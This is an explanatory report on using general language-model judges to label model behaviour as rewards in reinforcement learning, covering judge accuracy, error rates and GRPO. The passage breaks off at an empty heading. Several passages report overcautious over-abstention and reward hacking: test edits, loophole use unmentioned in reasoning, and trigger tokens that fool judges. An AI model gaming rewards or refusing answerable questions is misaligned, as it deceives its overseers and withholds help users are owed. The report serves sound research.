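# Classifying Model Behaviour with a General Reward Model, and What Its Errors Do to Training

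## What does it mean to reward a model by category of behaviour?

A language model first learns by imitating text, and is then trained with reinforcement learning in a later stage called post-training. It writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a second model that has learned which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks answers against an answer key. Some training schemes instead have a language model read each response and classify its behaviour as a correct answer, an admission of ignorance, a refusal or an act of cheating. Each category has a fixed reward. The classifying model makes mistakes, and the algorithm treats the resulting rewards as if they were correct.

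### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For a given prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over every text it could write, and training shifts probability from some texts to others. A trajectory is everything the policy produces on one task, which is a single response for a model that answers questions and the whole multi-step run for an agent. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for judges of agents that operate a computer, a trajectory consists of the user's instruction followed by a series of screenshots and actions, with each action producing the next screenshot. The judge reads all of it and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure, along with a verdict on each step.

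*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four steps. The policy samples several trajectories for the same prompt. A verifier (any checker that supplies the reward) scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the group average. It then raises the probability of the trajectories that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. No step checks the verifier's scores against the truth, so if the verifier rewards a wrong answer as if it were right, the policy becomes more likely to write that answer.

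Suppose a model answers factual questions from memory and is rewarded by the category of each response, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining ("I don't know") and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with these three rewards in *TruthRL*.

### Where the reward comes from

A scalar preference model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, and it outputs one number for any new response. The designer cannot tell from that number whether a response scored well because it was accurate, courteous or long. A judge here is a language model that receives a description of some categories and returns a label, and the designer has assigned a reward to each label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses both in one training run. On harmless prompts, a preference model called Skywork scores how helpful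 the response is, while GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, decides whether the response is a refusal. The reward is the average of the two scores.

Rules and tests are the third source. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the main reasons to prefer such a check where one is available: a program returns the same score every time using almost no compute, whereas a learned reward is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. But many tasks can't be checked by a program. For example, a program can match the words "I don't know", but it will miss most other ways of declining to answer, and it cannot distinguish an honest shortcut from a dishonest one in an agent's run.

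Large training efforts mix the sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes a reward system with rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. In a comparison over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers did 2.0% better on average than a plain mathematical answer checker. For written research reports, a language model applies a rubric and returns a label of satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

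A judge is "general" if nobody trained it for the particular categories it has to assign. The designer can add or change a category quickly by writing or editing a paragraph in the judge's prompt, without collecting a new labelled training set. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a grader to assess whether responses complied or refused, and in what manner. They labelled 518 responses by hand to tune its prompts, whereas an earlier system built on human judgments had used more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

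In exchange, the designer has to place a lot of trust in the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is generally optimistic about imperfect rewards, but it still concedes that rubric-based schemes depend strongly on the quality of the verifier. The judge has to interpret the category as the designer does and recognise it in what it reads. It can identify a refusal from the text alone, but to judge whether an answer is correct without an answer key, it has to rely on its own knowledge. It also has to stay accurate on trajectories that the designer can't test in advance, because the policy will change during training and write new things.

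Some designs give the judge a simpler task. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives the judge only the model's final answer, without the reasoning before it. When the question has an answer, the judge labels the response as abstaining, correct or incorrect. When the question lacks the information needed to answer it, the judge decides only whether the model abstained.

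### Counting the judge's mistakes

Suppose the question-answering model writes 100 responses, and a careful human check finds that 50 are correct, 20 abstain and 30 are wrong. A judge then sorts the same 100 responses. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives a count and, in brackets, its share of the row total.

| True category | Judged correct | Judged abstaining | Judged wrong | Total |
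|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44 (0.88) | 1 (0.02) | 5 (0.10) | 50 |
| Abstaining | 0 (0.00) | 18 (0.90) | 2 (0.10) | 20 |
| Wrong | 6 (0.20) | 3 (0.10) | 21 (0.70) | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 22 | 28 | 100 |

The shares in brackets form the confusion matrix, which gives, for each true category, the probability that the judge assigns each label. The diagonal entries are the correct labels, which the judge assigns 83 times in 100. That figure leaves out most of what matters for training, because the other 17 cases differ in how much they harm it.

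A false positive is a bad trajectory that wrongly earns the reward. Six of the 30 wrong answers pass as correct, a false positive rate of 20%. A false negative is a good trajectory that fails to earn it; 6 of the 50 correct answers suffer this, or 12%. Youden's index, written J, puts the two together. It is the rate at which good trajectories earn the reward minus the rate at which bad ones do:

J = 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68

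J also equals 1 minus both error rates (1 − 0.12 − 0.20). Rad and colleagues explain that J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards good and bad equally often, and negative for one that rewards the bad more often.

With three categories, J depends on which behaviours count as bad. The 0.68 compares correct answers with wrong ones and leaves out abstentions. If abstentions also count as bad, the judge rewards 6 of 50 bad trajectories and J rises to 0.76, even though the judge hasn't changed. J also doesn't reflect the three wrong answers that the judge misclassified as abstentions, which received no reward but should have been penalised.

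The opposite error is a false flag, where the judge puts a trajectory in a penalised category it doesn't belong to. In this example, the judge puts 7 of the 70 responses that are not wrong (5 correct answers and 2 abstentions) in the penalised category "wrong", a false-flag rate of 10%. Precision is the share of trajectories given a label that actually fit it. The judge labels 28 responses "wrong", of which 21 are wrong and 7 are the false flags, so the label's precision is 75%.

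Precision depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose training reduces the number of wrong responses to 50 in 1,000. The judge still flags 70% of those, or 35, and 10% of the 950 correct responses, or 95. Precision has fallen to 35 out of 130, or about 27%. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but nearly three in four of its penalties now fall on correct responses. If misconduct is already rare when training begins, such as cheating by an agent that mostly behaves, precision is low from the start.

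### From reward to update

The size of the reward does not by itself determine what happens to a trajectory. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that many later projects have adopted, what counts is the advantage: how much better a trajectory did than the others for the same prompt. For trajectory i in a group of G, with rewards r₁ to r_G,

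Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage makes the trajectory more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question; four are enough to see the mechanism.

If the four responses to one question are correct, abstaining, wrong and wrong, their rewards are +1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.51, the abstention +0.30 and each wrong answer −0.90. The update favours abstaining here because its reward of 0 is above the group's mean. On an easier question, the group might contain three correct answers and one abstention. The mean is then 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the abstention gets an advantage of −1.73,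 so the update discourages abstaining even though its reward is still 0.

The advantage of −1.73 is large for a response that fell only 0.75 short of the mean because the method divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards in a group agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, and some variants drop the division. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every response has an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal.

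### When the model should answer

With a perfect judge, the three rewards imply a definite rule of conduct. Let p be the model's chance of being right if it answers a given question. Answering earns +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 is above 0, which happens when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.7 an answer earns +0.4 on average, and at p = 0.3 it earns −0.4.

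A designer can move the confidence threshold for answering by changing the rewards and penalties. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. A penalty of 1 gives the 50% threshold, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess always has a better expected score than admitting ignorance, which is their explanation of why models trained and tested on right-or-wrong scoring bluff so much. Rewarding abstention also raises the threshold. If "I don't know" earned +0.5 and a wrong answer lost 1 point, the model would need to be 75% sure before answering.

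The same threshold holds on average under GRPO. If a share q of the responses to a question attempt an answer and the rest abstain, the expected mean reward is q(2p − 1). An abstention earns 0, which is above that mean exactly when p is below one half.

The 50% rule describes the best policy under these rewards, but training does not always reach it. *KARL* (2026) tracked Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training with the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and found that it came to abstain too often. Most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earned the highest reward in them. The model uses the same weights for every question, so the habit presumably spreads from questions it cannot answer to questions it can. Excessive abstention therefore does not prove that the judge is faulty.

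### Error rates and their consequences

Real judges make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders may occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. The confusion matrix shows how often a judge errs, but not what a policy learns from the errors, which can depend heavily on where they occur.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs, to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that one question. A different judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts then refused 98% of new questions of that kind. Eleven mistakes would barely raise the judge's error rate over a large training set, and Yue and Vance report that the damage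 did not show in the trained model's overall accuracy or abstention rate either.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reached a compatible view from a survey of 58 studies, much of it on mathematics and code, where a true label is available for comparison. They distinguish random errors, whose probability depends only on the true category, from systematic errors, which correlate with some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A judge's blind spot for one type of question is systematic in a wider sense. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it, and they conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. This evidence applies to categories such as "refused" or "cheated" only by analogy, though the training loop is the same.

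A developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong before training, using a fixed set of trajectories with known labels. But how the errors affect what the policy learns depends not only on their frequency but also on which trajectories the judge gets wrong and whether the policy can learn to produce more of them.

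## How accurately do general judges sort trajectories?

Researchers who checked general judges against reference labels in 2025 and 2026 report results ranging from 94% agreement to barely better than chance. Some of that spread reflects how hard the categories are to recognise. Much of it comes from the choice of test cases and measure, since the same judge can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

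### Four measures of a judge

Classification accuracy is the share of all trajectories that the judge labels correctly, which was 83% in the invented example of 100 answers. It flatters a judge when one category dominates. If 50 agent runs in 1,000 involve cheating, a judge that never reports cheating is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by working out the accuracy within each true category and averaging the results. The judge that never reports cheating gets every honest run right and every dishonest one wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. With two categories, the measure is Youden's index on another scale:

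balanced accuracy = (1 + J) / 2

A balanced accuracy of 50% therefore means J = 0, and 75% means J = 0.5.

Cohen's kappa compares two labellers and removes the agreement they would reach by luck. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example of 100 answers, the true shares were 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the judge's were 0.50, 0.22 and 0.28. Multiplying the two shares for each category and adding the products gives a chance agreement of p_e = 0.378, so κ = (0.83 − 0.378) / 0.622, or about 0.73. Chance agreement is lower when there are more categories, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 with two equally common categories and 0.76 with six.

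Pairwise accuracy measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that test this. JudgeBench uses difficult pairs, and LLMBar pairs a response that follows an instruction with one that subtly departs from it. A high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that the judge can classify single responses. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. On one question it gives the right answer 9 and the wrong answer 7, and on another it gives the right answer 5 and the wrong answer 3. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% because it prefers the right answer both times. But to sort answers into "correct" and "wrong", it needs one cut-off for all questions, and no cut-off classifies more than three of these four answers correctly.

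With a cut-off of 6, the judge passes both answers to the first question and fails both answers to the second. If GRPO compares the answers to each question, the rewards in each group are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If the designer had used the raw scores as rewards, GRPO would have subtracted each question's mean and favoured the right answer both times. Category rewards prevent this correction because the judge labels each answer before GRPO compares them.

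### Labels for visible acts

Agreement is highest where the label is almost explicit in the trajectory. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label what coding agents were doing at each point in a run. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the judge put every turn into one of five phases: locating the bug, reproducing it, fixing it, verifying the fix, or something else. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it put every tool call into one of ten types, such as inspecting a file or running a test. Many of these labels follow almost directly from the command the agent typed.

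Three people labelled 200 of the trajectories, producing 15,610 labels. The judge agreed with them on about 94.2% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.929. But nearly all of those labels describe single steps, and a category reward needs one label for the whole trajectory. With about 78 labels per trajectory, the judge and the annotators differ on an average of four or five labels in each. These disagreements hardly matter if the category depends on the general course of the trajectory, but a single mistake can change the category if it depends on whether one forbidden step occurred, such as editing the tests.

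Only 50 of the labels applied to a whole trajectory. For these, the judge had to name the earliest stage at which a failed repair went wrong. Its agreement with each of the three annotators ranged from 87.5% to 100%, but each annotator had about 17 such cases, so one disagreement changes the percentage by about six points. The judge also received the list of source files that the correct fix had changed, which a judge used during training may not have.

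Fan and colleagues gave each annotator a separate share of the trajectories, so no two people labelled the same step. The judge agreed with the annotator on 79.8% of Terminal-Bench actions in one share and 97.3% in another. The first share may have contained harder runs, or its annotator may have understood the ten types differently. With one human label per step, we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the judge's 94% agreement is higher or lower than a second person's would have been.

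*Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (Wang, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a category reward requires. The study simulated a school shooting, with language models playing 80 civilians. GPT-4.1 read each civilian's full record and assigned it one of six behaviours: running with the crowd, running independently, hiding at once, hiding after running, freezing, or fighting. Two graduate students labelled 60 of the records and agreed on 44. GPT-4.1 was 88.6% accurate on those 44.

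The judge's mistakes were concentrated in the two hiding categories. Only half of the records it labelled "hiding after running" belonged there, while its labels for freezing and fighting were always right. It did well on both running categories, although they differ partly in motive (the definitions mention herd panic for one and a quick assessment of the surroundings for the other). The hiding categories differ mainly in the order of events. With 44 records spread over six categories, one or two cases can change any of these results.

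### The ceiling set by human disagreement

The 88.6% figure leaves out the 16 records on which the students disagreed, which are likely to be the hard ones. On all 60 records, the judge matched the first student 78.3% of the time and the second 71.7%. It matched both students on 39 records. On the 16 disputed records, it matched the first student 8 times, the second 4 times, and neither 4 times.

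No judge could have matched both students everywhere. Where they disagree, it can agree with at most one of them. If a is the share of cases on which two people agree, a judge's average agreement with the pair is therefore at most

(1 + a) / 2

Here a is 0.733, so the ceiling is about 87%. GPT-4.1, the judge, agreed with the students 75% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (73.3%). That doesn't show it is good enough to use as a reward, because a policy trained on either student's labels would also have received many rewards that the other student considered wrong.

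Researchers often deal with disagreement by having the annotators discuss the case and settle on one label. This gives the judge one label to match, but it doesn't make the category any clearer. Dropping the disputed cases raises the measured accuracy and hides how the judge behaves on borderline trajectories. The judge will still have to classify such trajectories during training, because the policy will produce them.

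### Meeting a single requirement

Many reward schemes break a task into written criteria and have the judge decide whether a response satisfies each one. Pan and colleagues built their benchmark from 3,486 such decisions, using real model responses and criteria that people had written or checked. They report balanced accuracy, which converts easily to J.

The scores depend largely on how the researchers sorted the cases. Four strong models first judged every criterion for a response in one pass, and the researchers discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed became the easy half of the benchmark. The rest went to two other judges, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which read the earlier models' reasons and gave a verdict. If the two agreed, the case joined the hard half with their verdict as its label;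 otherwise the researchers discarded it.

Of the 18 judges used across the two halves, 12 attempted the hard half. Their balanced accuracy on it ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corresponds to a J of only 0.11, to 84.8% for o3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 56.0%.

Four models attempted both halves, and all of them did much worse on the second:

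| Judge | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |

The models did the same task in both columns, so the drop of 14 to 28 points comes from selecting cases on which strong models disagree. Accuracy on the hard half therefore doesn't estimate how often a judge would err on ordinary responses. Even the easy half excludes the cases on which the four models agreed from the start, which were presumably the easiest.

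The labels also limit the scores. Two people labelled a random sample of 160 cases and agreed with the benchmark's label on 85%, so a judge that matched them perfectly would have scored only about 85% on that sample. The winning score of 84.8% is close to that limit. Because o3 had helped set the hard labels, it had an advantage and may have gained credit for repeating its own mistakes.

### Success at a task

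It is often harder to tell whether an agent completed its task than to tell what it did, because the evidence may be spread over dozens of screens. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, the largest test in this report of how well judges can tell whether a task was completed. It contains 931 runs by four agents on Android phones, covering 289 tasks in 68 apps. Two to four graduate students watched each run, marked it as a success or a failure, and resolved any disagreement by discussion. Successes made up 52.8% of the runs, so a judge that always answered "success" would be right that often.

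The researchers combined six judging methods with five language models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from the simplest method, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash received up to 48 screenshots from the run along with the agent's actions. With GPT-5-mini, the same method reached 90.8%. In one of the more elaborate methods, the judge received only the final screen and a description of its contents. With GPT-5-mini, that method produced the lowest score in the study. More images did not always help. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 blurred ones.

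The best judge was probably somewhat less accurate than a typical human annotator, even though its accuracy was slightly higher than the 88.4% rate at which pairs of annotators agreed. Accuracy here means agreement with the final label, not with another annotator. When two annotators disagree about a yes-or-no label, the final label must match one of them. If every run had had two annotators, the average annotator would therefore have matched the final label on 88.4% of runs plus half of the remaining 11.6%, or 94.2%. Annotators had an advantage in this comparison, though, because they had a say in the final label.

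Wang, Gu and colleagues also compared the judge with a program. AndroidWorld, one of the six sources of tasks, comes with rules that inspect the state of the phone after a run, and these rules agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of its runs. The simple judge reached 92.2% with GPT-5-mini, or five more errors in 205 runs. It was 88.8% accurate with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba. But when GPT-5.2 reported a success it was right 93.7% of the time, while Qwen was right 80.2% of the time. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, but it would affect training, because a run earns its reward when the judge reports a success.

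### Judges that can inspect the result

A judge that only reads a log is limited to the evidence in that log. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that could use tools to look for further evidence. The benchmark has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks, which involve files and databases, office software, or research questions. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, so the judge could open the files or query the database itself.

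They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of genuine successes that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. The gain was largest on office tasks. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than two on database tasks. A judge that can look at a slide sees directly whether the agent changed it correctly, which is often unclear from a list of mouse clicks.

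Tools did not make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% just by reading, better than GPT-5-mini with tools at low or the highest reasoning effort, though not at medium. More reasoning did not reliably help either. With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 72.4% at low effort to 76.0% at medium, then fell to 73.8% at the highest setting.

F1 gives no credit for correctly rejecting failures, so very different judges can get the same score. On a set where half of the runs succeed, a judge that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 67%. A strict judge that accepts half of the successes and no failures also has an F1 of 67%, although its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for the judge that accepts everything. Several of the reading judges scored below 67% on average, and the scores don't show whether they were guessing or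 were too strict. Some of the gains from tools are also hard to interpret, since a judge can raise its F1 by accepting more runs. Accepting more runs can't explain the best results on PowerPoint tasks, where DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 58.4% to 83.1%. If about half of those runs succeeded, accepting everything would have scored only about 67%.

### Truth and intent

The judge may need knowledge that isn't in the trajectory to decide whether a claim is true. The research questions in AJ-Bench come closest to testing this. An answer lists several items, and the judge has to check each one against the facts, such as whether a release date is correct.

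Eight of the 13 judges without tools scored between 80% and 82% on the questions that called for deep searching. Such close agreement among very different models is suspicious, and they may have been accepting almost every item. If 68% of the items were correct, a judge that accepted all of them would score 81%. The high scores therefore may not mean that the models judged these questions better than office tasks, where GPT-5, for example, scored between 45% and 62%. On questions that called for broad searching, the reference labels came from a vote among six language models, including GPT-5, so scores there measure agreement with other models as much as truth. Tools raised scores on both kinds of question by between 5 and 19 points.

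Intent is harder to judge, even for human labellers. An agent that edits a failing test may be repairing a faulty test or trying to pass without solving the problem, and the edit can look the same in both cases. One way to avoid this problem is to build trajectories whose intent is known in advance. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) does this with reward hacks, which collect the reward without doing the intended work. A coding agent produced the trajectories from prompts designed for the purpose, and people verified them. In some, a simulated user trusts the agent too readily and accepts the hack, which could mislead a judge that relies on the user's reaction.

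Synthetic hacks come with known labels, but a policy may discover others during training that look quite different. The benchmark also has the judge compare trajectories, a set-up inspired by GRPO. Comparison can make an unusual run stand out, so a detection rate measured this way, like pairwise accuracy, is weak evidence of how well a judge performs when it reads one trajectory at a time.

Sometimes the text contains no sign of intent. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes that a monitor reading the text has trouble catching models that exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Its proposed detector measures how much reasoning effort the model puts in, and it worked on mathematics and code tasks. Reaching the reward with little real reasoning suggests that the model used a loophole, a clue that a general judge reading the transcript would miss.

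### Does accuracy fall as labels become less visible?

The headline figures give some support to the idea that general judges are less accurate on task success than on visible acts. One might expect their accuracy to fall further on truth and intent.

| Study | What the judge decides | Where the reference labels come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Type of each step, mostly | One person per step | 94.2% agreement |
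| Wang, Lucas and colleagues | Behaviour over a whole run, six categories | Two people, who agreed on 73.3% | 75% average agreement; 88.6% on undisputed cases |
| Pan and colleagues | Whether a response meets one criterion | Two models, on the hard half | 55.7–84.8% balanced accuracy, hard half |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Success or failure | Two to four people, who agreed on 88.4% | 76.4–90.9% accuracy |
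| Shi and colleagues | Success, or truth of listed items | People, scripts and a vote of models | 53.5–77.3% F1 |

The figures can't establish a trend, though, because too much else changes from row to row. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4.1, and the crowd study asked for one of six labels while the phone study asked for one of two. The selection of cases is an even bigger problem. In RubricEval, four judges lost between 14 and 28 points even though the kind of label stayed the same. The gap between labelling steps (94.2%) and the worst phone judge (76.4%) is 18 points, so a difference in how the researchers picked their cases could account for all of it.

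Human agreement doesn't follow the expected order either. The two students in the crowd study had a kappa of 0.68 on behaviours that were mostly visible. The same formula gives about 0.77 for success or failure in the phone study, assuming its annotators used the two labels about equally often. People can agree more on a precise question about an outcome than on a vague question about an act.

A proper test would give the same judges the same trajectories and ask several questions about each, covering what the agent did, whether it succeeded, whether its claims were true and whether it meant to deceive. For every question, it would report balanced accuracy and how often human raters agreed with each other. Judges would probably still score lowest on intent, if only because people would disagree about it more often, which limits how well any judge can match their labels.

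## Where do the misclassifications come from?

A judge can be wrong because the categories are unclear, because it lacks the evidence, because it responds to the style of a trajectory, or because of how the designer words its prompt and processes its output. Some of these causes make a judge too generous, and others make it too strict. Several produce the same mistake on similar trajectories, so the errors don't average out.

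### Categories with unclear borders

Suppose the question-answering model, which earns +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, is asked when a bridge opened. It writes, "I'm not certain, but probably 1932." The response gives an answer but also admits doubt, so it isn't clear from the three category names alone how to classify it.

If the designer meant a hedged response that gives a date to count as an answer, but the judge calls it an abstention, the model misses out on a point when the date is right and avoids a one-point penalty when it is wrong. If the designer meant it to count as an abstention, but the judge grades the date, the model gains a point when its guess is right and loses one when it is wrong. The judge may well apply its reading consistently, in which case it misclassifies nearly every hedged answer in the same way.

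A longer run can more easily fit more than one category. *COCOABENCH* (2026) tests agents on 153 tasks that combine web search, image reading and coding. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 712 failed runs by cause, with nine codes grouped under reasoning and planning, tool use, and visual grounding (noticing and interpreting what is on the screen). In one example, an agent loses its early findings because its memory is limited, and it fetches the same research papers repeatedly until the run ends. The paper files this under "tool result hallucination", a code that covers lost context, but the failure also fits the definition of "infinite loop".

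Two other illustrations concern the same task, in which OpenAI's Codex had to name the month with the highest profit margin and the year with the most volatile margins. In one, an example of a format error, Codex's answer of May, at 26.0%, is correct but incomplete. In the other, an example of failing to look at the screen, May is wrong and the expected answer is March, at 15.3%. The illustrations may refer to different regions in the data, but as printed, the same answer is correct in one and wrong in the other. If a taxonomy's designers can describe a case in two ways, a judge working from their definitions can too.

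*COCOABENCH* lets the judge assign several codes to one run, which makes overlap between them fairly harmless. A category reward usually needs a single label, so when categories overlap the judge has to pick one, and small details of wording may determine which reward the trajectory gets.

### Evidence the judge never receives

A designer can remove the evidence that a category depends on, as happened with the same classifier. The judge received the task, the expected answer, the agent's answer and a text record of the run. To keep the record short, the team deleted every screenshot and kept only the beginning of each tool result: 500 characters of a page's text, 300 of its underlying code, and 600 for most other actions. Any decisive evidence further down a page was missing from the record.

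Yet 29% of the codes that the judge assigned were for visual grounding. In one of the team's examples, Codex processed a climbing video and reported a height of 8,710 metres where the label showed 8,690. From those two numbers alone, a judge can detect that the answer is wrong, but it would need the video frame to determine whether the agent misread a digit, looked at the wrong label or made a mistake later on. The agent's written reasoning in the record may help, but it usually won't reveal that the agent misread an image. Some of the visual codes must therefore be guesses based on the type of task.

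The team reports no comparison with human labels, so the size of the error is unknown. The judge's task was also easier than that of a judge used for training, because its prompt included the expected answer and stated that the run had failed. When the log lacks evidence of the outcome, a judge that must decide whether a run succeeded will accept failed runs if it relies on the agent's closing claim, and reject successful ones if it requires proof.

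A complete log doesn't help if the judge lacks the knowledge to assess a claim, and that gap can make it too strict or too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Zhou and colleagues of a verifier that had no answer key. It rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes look more plausible.

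### Responses that look right

A language model can also judge a response by features that merely tend to accompany good answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving judges responses that consisted only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening, such as "Thought Process:". According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models are now old, and newer judges may do better. But this weakness would not show up in ordinary accuracy figures, because a benchmark of sincere answers contains almost no responses of this kind.

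Li and colleagues searched for triggers among the tokens (words or parts of words) that the judge was likely to produce. The triggers they found raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat that as an upper bound, because more realistic additions to a response did less damage. With those additions, judges built on Llama had false positive rates between 27.5% and 58%, while the rates for judges built on Qwen or Gemma never exceeded 23%.

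These experiments used meaningless text, but wording also affects the reward for real solutions. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a model that scored each step of the policy's reasoning. When they rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, which means that much of what the policy had learned was a style of writing.

Length and confidence could mislead a judge in the same way. Detailed, assured answers are often good, so a judge that relies on those traits will pass long, confident answers that are wrong and fail short or hesitant ones that are right. A judge that prefers prose like its own would unfairly favour a policy from the same model family. Position bias, a preference for the response in a particular position, matters less here because the judge classifies one trajectory at a time, but the order in which the prompt lists the categories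 could have a similar effect.

### Prompts, cut-offs and parsers

*COCOABENCH* prompted its judge to apply a code if the failure "partially or primarily" matched it, and to err on the side of inclusion. This suits a team looking for every possible cause of failure, but in a reward scheme it would lead to many more false flags.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 50 runs in 1,000 involve cheating. A cautious judge catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs, which gives 35 correct flags and 19 false ones. With a more inclusive prompt, it catches 90% but wrongly flags 10%, which gives 45 correct flags and 95 false ones. The change catches ten more cheating runs but also penalises 76 more honest ones. If the judge outputs a score, lowering the cut-off for a category has the same effect.

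The program that reads the judge's reply can also introduce errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) could not extract a label from 28 replies, fewer than 0.1% of the total, and replaced each with a label chosen effectively at random. But 21 of the 28 came from one model, Llama 4 Maverick. A designer who gave unreadable verdicts a reward of zero would penalise whatever in the trajectory had caused them, such as extreme length.

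Rule-based verifiers also have to parse the policy's answer, and small differences in settings can change the result. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Esther Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical value. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 has this effect, which makes it wrong for counting problems, though it is sensible for decimals.

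The differences are smaller on answers that a model actually writes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) applied four rules to about 200,000 answers from the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Exact matching accepted 24.7% of them and the most flexible rule accepted 26.3%. If the extra answers were correct, exact matching missed about one in sixteen correct answers. The missed answers were mainly in particular formats. On a sample of intervals and coordinates weighted towards disputed cases, exact matching agreed with human labels 63.5% of the time, while a rule that ignored differences in spacing and typesetting agreed 96.0% of the time.

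### Too generous or too strict?

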